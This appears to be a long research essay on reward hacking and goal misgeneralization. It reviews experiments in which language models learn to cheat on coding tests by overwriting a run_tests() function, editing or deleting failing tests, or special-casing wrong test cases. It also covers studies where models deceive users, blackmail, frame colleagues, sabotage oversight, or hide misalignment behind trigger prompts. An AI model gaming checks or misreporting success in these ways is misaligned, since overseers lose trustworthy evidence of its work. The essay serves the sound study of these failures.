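|---|---|---|
| Scoring the behaviour under the training reward | Every answer rewarded as correct was correct, and a wrong choice of A would have earned no such credit | Goal misgeneralization |
| Distribution shift | Susceptible models kept choosing A when the right answer moved | Goal misgeneralization |
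| Internal evidence | The reasoning often reached the right number before the model chose A | A learned habit of choosing A, with the mathematical ability intact |
| Further training on shuffled answers | This often cured the mathematics, but not always the other tasks | The original training signal for the mathematics, the disposition for the rest |

The result in the last row depends on which model and task the investigator tests. Someone who tested only Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics would see the failure disappear and blame the original training signal, while someone who tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU would see it persist and blame the disposition. Even the first investigator could not blame the reward function, because the researchers fixed the failure by moving the answers and kept the same scoring rule.

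### Honest programs that taught a model to cheat

In the always-A experiment, the test questions differed from the training questions. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed that difference too. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass all the tests, a program had to treat that case specially and return the wrong output for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

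They then swapped the prompt between collecting the solutions and training on them:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini solve problems under a system prompt, a standing instruction, that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, or it wouldn't be rewarded. It hacked 28 percent of the time under this prompt.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. Another language model judged which solutions were hacks, and the researchers also checked by hand. They ended up with 146 examples.
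3. They deleted the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the problems and the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before each program.

The third step was ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. The filter served as the reward, since it determined which behaviour the training reinforced.

The model then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems from the same distribution. When the researchers trained on honest solutions but kept the system prompt, hacking fell.

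Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning. In the training set, 50 percent of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a condition to work around it, but decided to write the correct logic first and produced an honest program. The program passed the filter, so training reinforced the thoughts about special-casing along with it. Most traces were less suspicious than this one. Of ten that Azarbal drew at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

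Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs pass on a trait through patterns that a reader wouldn't notice. If this were the main cause, the effect should largely disappear when a different model learns from the same examples. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. But in every model, training with the prompt removed led to more hacking than training with it in place. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so subliminal learning may still have contributed there.

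The falls in the GPT-4.1 models make sense if the reasoning in the examples gets a model to think about hacking, while the finished programs show it not hacking. The same honest examples could then make a model that seldom hacks worse, because it has more to learn from the reasoning, and make a model that hacks all the time better, because it has more to learn from the programs.

The evidence that reasoning plays a role is still incomplete. The filter may have favoured problems that are hard to hack, where the closest a model can get to hacking is to think about it. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias but may not eliminate it. Training on the programs with the reasoning deleted would be a more direct check. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the main cause. Azarbal agreed that this comparison would be valuable.

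Training on honest solutions with the system prompt removed produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks, but this result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the system prompt. That training may have taught the model to hack when told to, rather than to hack in general.

Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They are almost certain that prompt swapping is not why today's most advanced models hack. They think those models probably hack because reinforcement learning finds high-scoring strategies and hacking is one of them, a more familiar explanation that they quote from the evaluation organization METR. Developers can also reduce hacking by swapping prompts the other way round, as in inoculation prompting.

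This failure doesn't fit the usual categories. The researchers had approved every program in the training set, so the scoring test finds no flawed reward. They don't call the failure goal misgeneralization either, because the training examples were not ambiguous about what to do on the test problems. A commenter on the post replied that there was a distribution shift, since the filter removed hacks in training and nothing removed them in testing. That is true of the responses, but the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

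### Does a confounded training set mean a flawed reward?

Shah and colleagues would not call the reward flawed, because they judge whether feedback was correct on the training data alone. One of their agents gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields for protection, but they earned no points. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, didn't have this problem. Both agents had the same reward function, so it is natural to blame the limited range of situations in the first agent's training.

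Mishra and colleagues classify their own experiment in the same way, which helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who checked every label in the always-A training set would find no mistakes, and would see the fault only by comparing the labels with one another.

The case for calling the reward flawed is that a reward shapes a model only through the scores it gives in training. The reward function would have marked A wrong on a shuffled question, but the model was never trained on one. If "the reward" means the scores actually given, always choosing A earned as much as solving every problem correctly, and more than a model could earn by solving only two-thirds of them. A designer who looked at those scores could have predicted the result.

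A flawed reward is defined as one that credits unwanted behaviour, so whether this reward was flawed depends on whether "behaviour" means only the option chosen or also how the model chose it. The reward never credited a wrong option, but it did credit the model every time it chose A without solving the problem.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* discusses the same dispute, using "outer" for failures of the reward and "inner" for failures of what the model learned. The essay recommends deciding first which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. In the always-A case, that division seems fairly clear. A reward function that scores one answer at a time can't detect that the right answers are all in the same place. Whoever assembles the questions can, and shuffling the order of the answers takes almost no effort. It therefore makes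 more sense to blame the training data than the reward function. But this problem doesn't fit the division Ngo draws in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, because a badly chosen set of correctly scored examples is neither an incorrect reward nor a bias in how the model generalizes.

### Does rewarding a right answer with bad reasoning?

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a flaw in the reward. The researchers studied a model trained on mathematics with rewards only for the final answer. Some of its solutions contained *Miracle Steps*, sudden jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. They then had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, and for 63 percent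 of the problems it had solved by other unsound routes. They suspect that the model had memorized many of the answers in its earlier training.

Miracle Steps fell by 71 percent when the reward was based on the whole solution, graded with a marking scheme for each problem. By the retraining test, the old reward was at fault. But if the memorization theory is right, the shortcut came from earlier training and the old reward only reinforced it.

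Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, rewarding correct answers, and on 19 of them the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. Adding a reward for dependence on the reasoning increased that dependence without reducing accuracy, which again suggests that the original reward left something out.

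The title of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) states the opposing view. The paper considers a training method that samples several responses to each question, gives each a reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a share s of the responses contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer with probability α, while unsound reasoning does so with probability β. The average reward is then sα + (1 − s)β, and responses with sound reasoning beat it on average by:

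α − [sα + (1 − s)β] = (1 − s)(α − β)

This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to produce the right answer, so rewarding right answers also favours sound reasoning. Memorized answers narrow the gap between α and β, because unsound reasoning then often leads to the right answer too. In the always-A training set, any reasoning earned full credit if the model then chose A.

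The filter in the coding experiment also gave equal credit to every solution it kept, whether the reasoning had considered special-casing or never mentioned the tests. Turner takes the result as support for the view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On that view, the training signal is wrong when it credits an honest program that came out of thoughts about cheating. The experiment itself supports only the narrower claim that training on text about hacking makes a model more likely to hack. It doesn't show which internal computations the training strengthened.

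The main objection to blaming the reward is that hacking fell when the prompt was left unswapped, even though the researchers still trained on honest solutions that the model had written under pressure to pass the tests. Reinforcing such reasoning was therefore not enough to cause the failure, which occurred only when the researchers had also deleted the instruction that explained why the model was thinking about hacks.

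## What happens when the reward and the model's starting tendencies are varied separately?

The prompt-swapping experiment varied the model's starting tendencies but not the reward, since the same filter served as the reward whether or not the researchers deleted the instruction. Two studies from late 2026 vary the reward as well. In both, models learned to cheat on coding tests whatever their starting tendencies. How far the misbehaviour spread beyond those tests depended much more on the prompt or on the model's earlier training.

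### Llama with and without the approving documents

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny varied three things when training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: whether the exploits in the coding environment were open or patched, whether they added an inoculation prompt, and whether they started from the original model or from a copy they had already trained on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. They ran each condition five times from the original model and four times from the document-trained copy.

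The standard prompt described both exploits, with a worked example of each, so the models did not have to discover them. One inoculation prompt added that the model's only goal was to get its solution past the grading script. The other asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

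To measure wider misbehaviour, the researchers averaged ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts out scenarios meant to tempt the model under test and another grades the transcripts for behaviours such as deceiving the user unprompted. The ninth was how often the model framed a colleague for breaking securities rules. The tenth was how often it reasoned or wrote emails in a misaligned way when it could use blackmail to stop its company from switching on a new monitoring system.

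The five hacking runs from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four from the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The ranges don't overlap, but nine runs is a small sample, so the researchers used a permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of five and a group of four, and the actual division gives the largest difference. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, or about 0.008, which is the smallest p-value an experiment of this size can produce. The comparison between document-trained hackers and inoculated hackers from the original model also gave a p-value of 0.008.

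The blackmail scenario accounts for part of the gap. Training on the documents raised the model's score there from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning, which alone adds about 0.09 to the ten-score average. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why this happened, and they note that critics have called the scenario unrealistic. Mixing in more ordinary text didn't help. Without that scenario, the two p-values rise to 0.016 and 0.024, and the average scores are:

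| | Original model | Document-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After training in the hackable environment | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Training in the hackable environment raised the original model's score by 0.033 and the document-trained model's score by 0.134, about four times as much. The interaction is:

0.432 − 0.298 − 0.298 + 0.265 = 0.101

The increase from the top left cell to the bottom right is 0.167, so about 60 percent of it appears only when both factors are present. The interaction is also positive on the multiplicative scale, where multiplying the two separate effects would give a score of about 0.335. But these are average scores, not counts of failures, so a developer can't use them to work out how many failures a repair would prevent.

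The models in the top row have had no reinforcement learning. This makes them poor stand-ins for models trained with a sound reward, because the training itself may change behaviour. The document-trained model's score rose from 0.298 to 0.334 after training in the patched environment, where hacking no longer earned reward. That leaves 0.098 of the 0.134 increase to attribute to the open exploits.

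The original model needs the same correction. If x is its score after training in the patched environment, the interaction becomes:

(0.432 − 0.334) − (0.298 − x) = x − 0.200

Models that did not hack scored lower than models that did, so x is below 0.298 and the interaction is below 0.098. If the patched training left the original model's score at 0.265, the interaction is 0.065. The interaction would be zero only if that training lowered the score to 0.200, a drop about twice as large as the rise that hacking caused. A positive interaction therefore looks likely, but it is not firmly established, because each score in the top row comes from a single model and the permutation tests compare pairs of conditions rather than testing the interaction.

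### Why hacking spread in some runs and not in others

In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models learned to hack without misbehaving more widely. The inoculation prompts gave the cheating an innocent explanation, which kept the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment from taking effect. The documents gave much the same explanation, but Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association. One of the two inoculation prompts worked unreliably on the document-trained model, although it agreed with the documents.

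A second experiment supports part of this account. The researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which hack their rewards also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. The original model did not strongly associate hacking with consequentialism, and learning to hack did not noticeably change its answers to ethical questions. Training on the documents alone also had little effect. A model that was trained on the documents and also learned to hack gave consequentialist reasons much more often.

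This is a nearly pure example of the conjunctive pattern, although consequentialist reasoning is hardly a failure. It shows that earlier training can determine what a model learns from a flawed reward, even if that training has little visible effect before the reward is applied. It also suggests, on weaker evidence, that documents can create a new association more easily than they can remove an old one. The inoculating documents contained about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in the original training, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger or more specific set might have worked.

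O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had more success with documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Their documents described AI systems that misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, with the invented word in the system prompt. When tested without the word, the model gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time and misbehaved in 17 percent of the broader tests. The rates were 49 and 41 percent for a model with the same prompt and fine-tuning but without the documents.

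Both models got the same bad advice, so the difference came from their starting tendencies. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports preliminary success with a related idea, which is to give the model, before reinforcement learning, a harmless and easily satisfied wish to score well. This reduced hacking at test time even where the reward had reinforced it.

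### Does inoculation remove the misbehaviour or hide it?

The evidence for inoculation prompting is good but not uniform. MacDiarmid and colleagues first reported that it worked against the spread of reward hacking, and Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with an open model and their own environment. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. Misalignment in that replication was low and inconsistent to begin with, which left little for inoculation to prevent. The result is therefore weak evidence against inoculation and better evidence that hacking does not always spread.

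More seriously, an inoculated model may have learned to misbehave only when the inoculation prompt is present, which researchers would miss because they normally test without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the prompt as a learned trigger and warns that restoring it, or even using a close paraphrase, can bring the harmful behaviour back. The subtitle of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) says more generally that common interventions can hide misalignment "behind contextual triggers". O'Brien and colleagues found this problem in their own method, where prompts resembling those used in the harmful fine-tuning increased misalignment even without the invented word.

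This affects how to read the low scores in *Shallow Beliefs*. The inoculated models clearly misbehaved less under the test conditions. To find out whether they were safe more generally, an investigator would have to rerun the wider evaluations with the inoculation text restored, and with prompts that resemble it. If the misbehaviour returned, the inoculation text would have changed where the bad disposition shows up without preventing it from forming.

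### A character that forbids cheating

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model trained to regard cheating as wrong would resist a reward for cheating. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. They first trained it to follow a constitution, a written statement of the character it should have. One of the constitution's five rules was never to game an evaluation. The other four covered harm, honesty, a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America, the last two being easy to measure.

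The hacking experiments used two versions of the constitution. In the "assigned rules" version, the stated reason to follow the rules was that they were in the model's constitution. The "value-grounded" version derived the other rules from the one about America. Both versions were taught through synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution.

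The researchers then trained the models for 50 steps in coding environments they knew were hackable. In some tasks, for instance, the model could edit the tests used to grade its work. As a control, they trained the two constitution-following models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the grader restored the original tests before running them.

The table below gives the percentage of tasks on which each model cheated in Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a benchmark run the same way for every model. Its coding problems have tests that contradict the task, so a model can pass only by cheating. The prompt includes an instruction to stop and report a faulty test instead of working around it.

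| Starting model | Before further training | After ordinary coding training | After training in hackable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 3 | not run | 38 |
| Assigned-rules character | 0.5 | 0.5 | 52 |
| Value-grounded character | below 6.4 | 6.4 | 13 |

The two characters are the only pair with both kinds of training. Treating the assigned-rules character as the worse starting tendency gives an interaction of:

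52 − 13 − 0.5 + 6.4 = 44.9 percentage points

With so few runs, the interaction of 45 points may be noise, so it doesn't establish that the reason a constitution gives for its rules determines whether a model learns to cheat. Khursheed and colleagues report that the two characters did not differ by more than repeated runs of the same training did. The 52 percent is an average of two runs, because they excluded a third whose outputs had broken down, and the 13 percent is an average of three. Each figure for ordinary coding training comes from a single run.

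The result is no easier to interpret when each character is compared with the original model. The original model was never trained on the ordinary tasks, so its score before further training has to serve as the baseline. By this measure, the assigned-rules character increased the effect of the hackable environments by (52 − 0.5) − (38 − 3) = 16.5 points, while the value-grounded character reduced it by at least 22 points. There is no obvious reason why one character would make a model more vulnerable and the other would protect it.

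Pooling the characters gives a steadier estimate. Across the five usable runs, the character-trained models cheated in 294 of 1,020 attempts (29 percent), while the original model cheated in 232 of 612 (38 percent). On Impossible-SWEbench, a harder benchmark, the rates were about 15 and 19 percent. Character training may have reduced cheating a little, but it did not prevent it. Training in the hackable environments was enough to make models cheat, whether or not they had a rule against it. Without those environments, none of the models cheated on more than 6.4 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

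Reminding the models of the rule during training did not help on the coding benchmarks either. In some runs, the researchers mixed in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. The same judge as before graded the answers, which made up about a quarter of the text that the models produced in training. The models cheated on the coding benchmarks at least as much as when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat.

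### Where the character still made a difference

The result was different on School of Reward Hacks, a set of 1,073 short, mostly non-coding tasks. Each prompt states a foolish way of grading the answer, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". After the same training in hackable environments, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model.

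In one example, which the researchers picked for its clear contrast, the task was to write a guide to smartphone battery problems, with a higher rating promised for more solutions. Before the hackable training, the original model listed 66 solutions, including "Turn off battery-heavy widgets" twice, and added a section on why the guide would score well. The value-grounded model listed 25. After the training, the original model still told the reader that more solutions meant a higher rating, while the value-grounded model gave a plain list of 20.

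The characters had already reduced this kind of gaming before the hackable training began, so the later gap is evidence that the benefit survived, not that the characters weakened the effect of the flawed reward. Mixing in questions about the constitution also reduced gaming here, although it had failed on the coding tests. With those questions, the assigned-rules model gamed 26 percent of the tasks and the value-grounded model gamed 24 percent, compared with 37 percent for both when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat.

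The starting tendency hardly mattered on the coding benchmarks but mattered a lot on the short tasks, so an investigator who looked at only one set of results would reach a conclusion that was right only for that set. The reward overrode the rule against gaming in the kind of situation that the reward covered, while the rule had more effect in other situations.

### The value of a second control

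Ordinary coding training, which did not reward cheating, raised the assigned-rules model's rate of gaming on the short tasks from 23 to 30 percent. Without this control, a researcher would probably have blamed the hackable environments for an increase of that size.

The same thing happened with lying. Khursheed and colleagues used MASK, a test that pressures a model to state something it believes is false. These are the percentages of questions on which the models lied:

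| Character | Before further training | After ordinary coding training | After training in hackable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.4 |
| Value-grounded | 18.2 | 22.7 | 20.0 |

The assigned-rules model lied 10.8 points more often after training that rewarded hacks than before it. Ordinary training accounts for 6.6 of those points, leaving 4.2 that could be due to rewarding hacks. The value-grounded model lied less after the hackable training than after the ordinary kind. Since the control has one run per character, even the 4.2 points could be chance.

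The control is also imperfect because the two kinds of training differed in their tasks as well as their rewards. The ordinary tasks were all bug fixes, while the hackable ones also included competitive programming and rebuilding parts of software libraries. Patching the exploits in an otherwise unchanged environment, as Jose and Stastny did, comes closer to changing the reward alone.

### Does hacking lead to wider misbehaviour?

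Hackable training mostly did not make gpt-oss-20b broadly misaligned. Khursheed and colleagues asked their models the kind of open-ended questions researchers use to detect *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. At most 0.5 percent of answers were seriously misaligned after every kind of training, with or without a character. However, the hackable training made the models slightly more likely to take harmful actions in simulated office scenarios.

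This is very different from the results with Llama. The model may not explain the difference, because the exploits, prompts and tests of misbehaviour also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Wider misbehaviour is therefore not necessarily the normal consequence of hacking. Nor can gpt-oss-20b's character training be credited with preventing it, since the original model didn't show it either.

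In an older experiment at OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied both the reward and the starting model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how they started with two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, one with safety training and one without. They trained each version with a grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers in four areas, including health and legal advice. Rewarding inaccurate answers made both versions broadly misaligned in many of these areas, but the effect was substantially stronger in the version without safety training.

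Here a bad reward was enough to cause wider misbehaviour from either starting point, though the starting point affected its extent. But a grader that rewards bad medical advice is a much cruder fault than a loophole in a test. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

The starting model also mattered less under a different training method. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on ready-made bad answers, the version without safety training became about as misaligned as the version with it. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from answers it produces itself. This explanation fits the loop in which a tendency leads to an exploit and the reward then strengthens the tendency, but it is still a hypothesis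 because the two experiments used different models as well as different methods.

### How much can a few runs show?

Each cell in these tables holds at most five runs, and often only one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives some idea of how much such small samples matter. The study collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each run, it recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

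A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. Some models that hardly hacked at first found an exploit and quickly began using it. Even with the same starting model, the onset shifted with the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. It also varied between runs of the same recipe. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset in five more, the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average.

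A lab with five runs per cell can easily misjudge when hacking takes over. A measurement at a fixed step could show heavy hacking in one cell and almost none in another, even if both would have looked the same a little later. Jose and Stastny partly avoid this by following their runs until hacking levels off. Khursheed and colleagues stop at 50 steps, and some of the variation between their runs may reflect how far each had got by then.

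The training recipe can also matter more than either factor in the table. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts from a few small runs when hacking will begin, and used it to choose a better order for the same training problems. With that order, models trained for 96.6 percent longer before hacking took over, even though the flawed reward and the starting model were the same. A four-cell table describes the effects of a reward and a starting tendency under one recipe, and another recipe could give quite different numbers.

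The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* described the exploits approvingly but also explained how they work, and those explanations may be part of why the model learned to hack sooner. Khursheed and colleagues trained each character only once, so a chance result of that run would look like an effect of the constitution.

Both studies also made hacking unusually easy to learn. Jose and Stastny described the exploits in the prompt, and Khursheed and colleagues made every environment in the main hacking runs exploitable. In an ordinary training run, where loopholes are rarer and nobody points them out, a model's starting tendencies could determine whether it finds one. These experiments would tend to understate the effect of those tendencies.

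## Why can retraining and distribution-shift tests disagree?

The experiments with Llama and gpt-oss-20b compared models that researchers had trained side by side. An investigator who starts with a single failed model has to infer the cause from the failure, usually by retraining the model under a better reward or by putting it in a new situation. These two tests can point to different causes for the same failure. One reason is that people use "retraining" for three procedures that test different things.

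### Three kinds of retraining

*Fresh retraining* starts from the model as it was before the rewarded stage and repeats that stage under the repaired reward. The model keeps everything it learned earlier, including its starting tendencies. The result shows whether the failure would have arisen with a sound reward.

*Onward retraining* continues training the failed model with the repaired reward. It shows whether that reward can remove the failure once the model already has it.

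*Filtered retraining* repeats the original training without the episodes in which bad behaviour earned reward. It shows whether the failure depended on those episodes.

*Steering RL Training* lets us compare fresh and filtered retraining. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function called run_tests() checked each answer, but the model could overwrite it with its own version. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 percent of its answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole open, it cheated on about 79 percent of the evaluation problems, even though the researchers had renamed the function for the evaluation. A copy trained from the same starting point with the loophole closed cheated on almost none.

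This is a very clear case of a flawed reward by the standard of fresh retraining. Filtered retraining gave a less clear result. The researchers left the loophole open but used the real tests to identify every successful cheat and exclude it from training, and cheating still rose gradually to 0.9 percent.

The filter removed answers that failed the real tests and passed only the model's own, but it kept answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the test function. These earned full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests, which is most of what it needs to cheat on a problem it can't solve. An investigator who knew only that cheating continued after every cheat was removed might blame the model's disposition, although the remaining episodes still rewarded unwanted behaviour. The filter in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* similarly removed dishonest programs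 but kept reasoning about how to write them.

Outside an experiment, developers rarely have a perfect detector of cheating, so some cheats go undetected. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) filtered answers in a similar coding environment with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model still learned to cheat, using answers that the probe failed to flag.

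### How onward retraining can miss a chain

Suppose a coding assistant learns to cheat on faulty tests and then starts deceiving users in other settings. The reward creates a disposition that spreads. Retraining from scratch with sound tests prevents the deception as well as the cheating, because the model never learns that disposition.

If a model has already learned to cheat on coding tests and to deceive in other settings, retraining it can stop the cheating but leave the deception in place, because the new rewards act only on the coding tasks. For the same reason, some models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A recovered on mathematics after being retrained on it, but kept choosing A in other subjects.

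*Conditional misalignment* cites a case of this kind from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models had learned to reward-hack and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents.

In the paper's own experiments, less of the misalignment survived retraining. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with unrequested security holes, which made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the questions look more like its earlier coding tasks, 0.41 percent of its answers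 were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

A rate of 0.41 percent is low, and the later examples did not quite repair the original training signal, because they taught good conversation rather than secure programming. But developers often try to fix a misbehaving model this way, with more training on good behaviour in general.

Onward retraining is also hard to interpret when it succeeds, because penalizing a habit for long enough may suppress it whatever its origin. If a model had picked up flattery from its original training text, penalties could remove the flattery even though no reward had caused it. Successful onward retraining shows that developers have found a way to remove the habit, but fresh retraining gives much better evidence about what caused it.

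### Repairs that introduce new flaws

Fresh retraining still depends on the repaired reward being sound. Programmers can close a loophole in a test script by finding the faulty line, but they can't do that for the many rewards that come from a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to repair a flawed reward model by giving it better data. They trained a language model to write replies as a counsellor, using a reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward rose throughout training, but quality, measured on a separate benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The language model had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as starting replies with "Okay". It almost never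 did this at first, but came to do it about 60 percent of the time.

In a separate run, another language model had searched the training outputs for such habits and listed 20. The researchers used this list to build about 15,000 new comparisons. Each paired a good reply that had none of the habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, trained a new reward model and used it to train the counsellor. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but most of the exploits were new.

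Someone who looked only at the quality scores would see that the failure persisted after the repair and might conclude that the reward was not to blame. Scoring the persistent behaviour under the *new* reward is a simple way to check this. Here that score kept rising, so the new reward was flawed too. The exploits also changed, which counts against a fixed disposition, since that would probably have produced the same habits again.

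The repair may have carried over some of the old reward model's other biases, because a reply counted as good in the new comparisons only if it scored above the 75th percentile under that model. The researchers also tried the repair only on counselling. Better data might work elsewhere, but an investigator can't assume that it has worked.

The usual tests of a reward model won't settle this. On a fixed set of test comparisons, the old counselling reward model agreed with the human preference 78.48 percent of the time and the new one 78.61 percent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a test can miss the problem. When developers correct one bias in a reward, training may push the model towards another bias they haven't corrected.

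Suppose a reward model scores answers by their true quality plus undeserved bonuses for length and confidence, and its developers remove the length bonus.

| Answer | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Short and cautious | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

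The repair switches training from favouring the long, cautious answer, which has a quality of 3, to favouring the overconfident answer, which has a quality of 1. The reward already included the confidence bonus before the repair, but the length bonus kept it from changing which answer training favoured.

Suppose the developers check their repair on a test set that contains only cautious answers. The old reward model preferred the longer of two equally good answers, and the new one gives both the same score. The repair looks perfect because the test set doesn't include the answer that would expose the remaining bias.

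Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score based on a fixed distribution of test responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected it. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. To tell these outcomes apart, the evaluator must examine what the model produces after training on the repaired reward, and track several biases at once. None of the 30 published repair methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

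They also produced the effect in a real model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Starting from a reward model's score R, they subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = R − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment tested the penalty at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

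A laboratory that measured only length would have called this repair a success. Retraining results can therefore mislead in two ways. A failure may persist because the new reward has its own flaw, or it may disappear only because an unmeasured failure has replaced it.

### What would the reward have been?

A distribution-shift test has a different weakness. Its result depends on how the original reward would have scored the behaviour in the new situation. Ngo noted that this can be unclear in very unfamiliar environments, but even a small change can make it unclear.

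Suppose a coding assistant earns 1 point when its program passes the tests in the project folder. During training the folder is locked, so the assistant can't touch the tests. After its release, users give it full access to their folders, and it starts deleting the tests that its programs fail. There are two natural ways to describe the reward it was trained on:

- R₁ gives 1 point if the program passes the tests that are in the folder when the assistant finishes.
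- R₂ gives 1 point if the program passes the tests that were in the folder when the assistant started.

| Situation | What the assistant does | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, folder locked | Writes a program that works | 1 | 1 |
| Training, folder locked | Writes a program that fails | 0 | 0 |
| After release, folder open | Writes a program that works | 1 | 1 |
| After release, folder open | Writes a program that fails and deletes the tests it failed | 1 | 0 |

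The two descriptions agree on every training episode, so no amount of training data from locked folders can show which is right. Deleting the tests would have scored well under R₁, which makes the failure a flawed reward, but badly under R₂, which makes it goal misgeneralization.

Reading the grading script is not enough to identify the reward function. If the script runs whatever tests it finds in the folder, R₁ is the reward function as written, but the programmers wrote the script for a locked folder. For an open one, they might well have restored the original tests before grading, as Khursheed and colleagues did for their ordinary bug-fixing tasks. If people had graded the work instead, there would be no script to read, and the reward function would depend on whether the graders would have noticed the missing tests.

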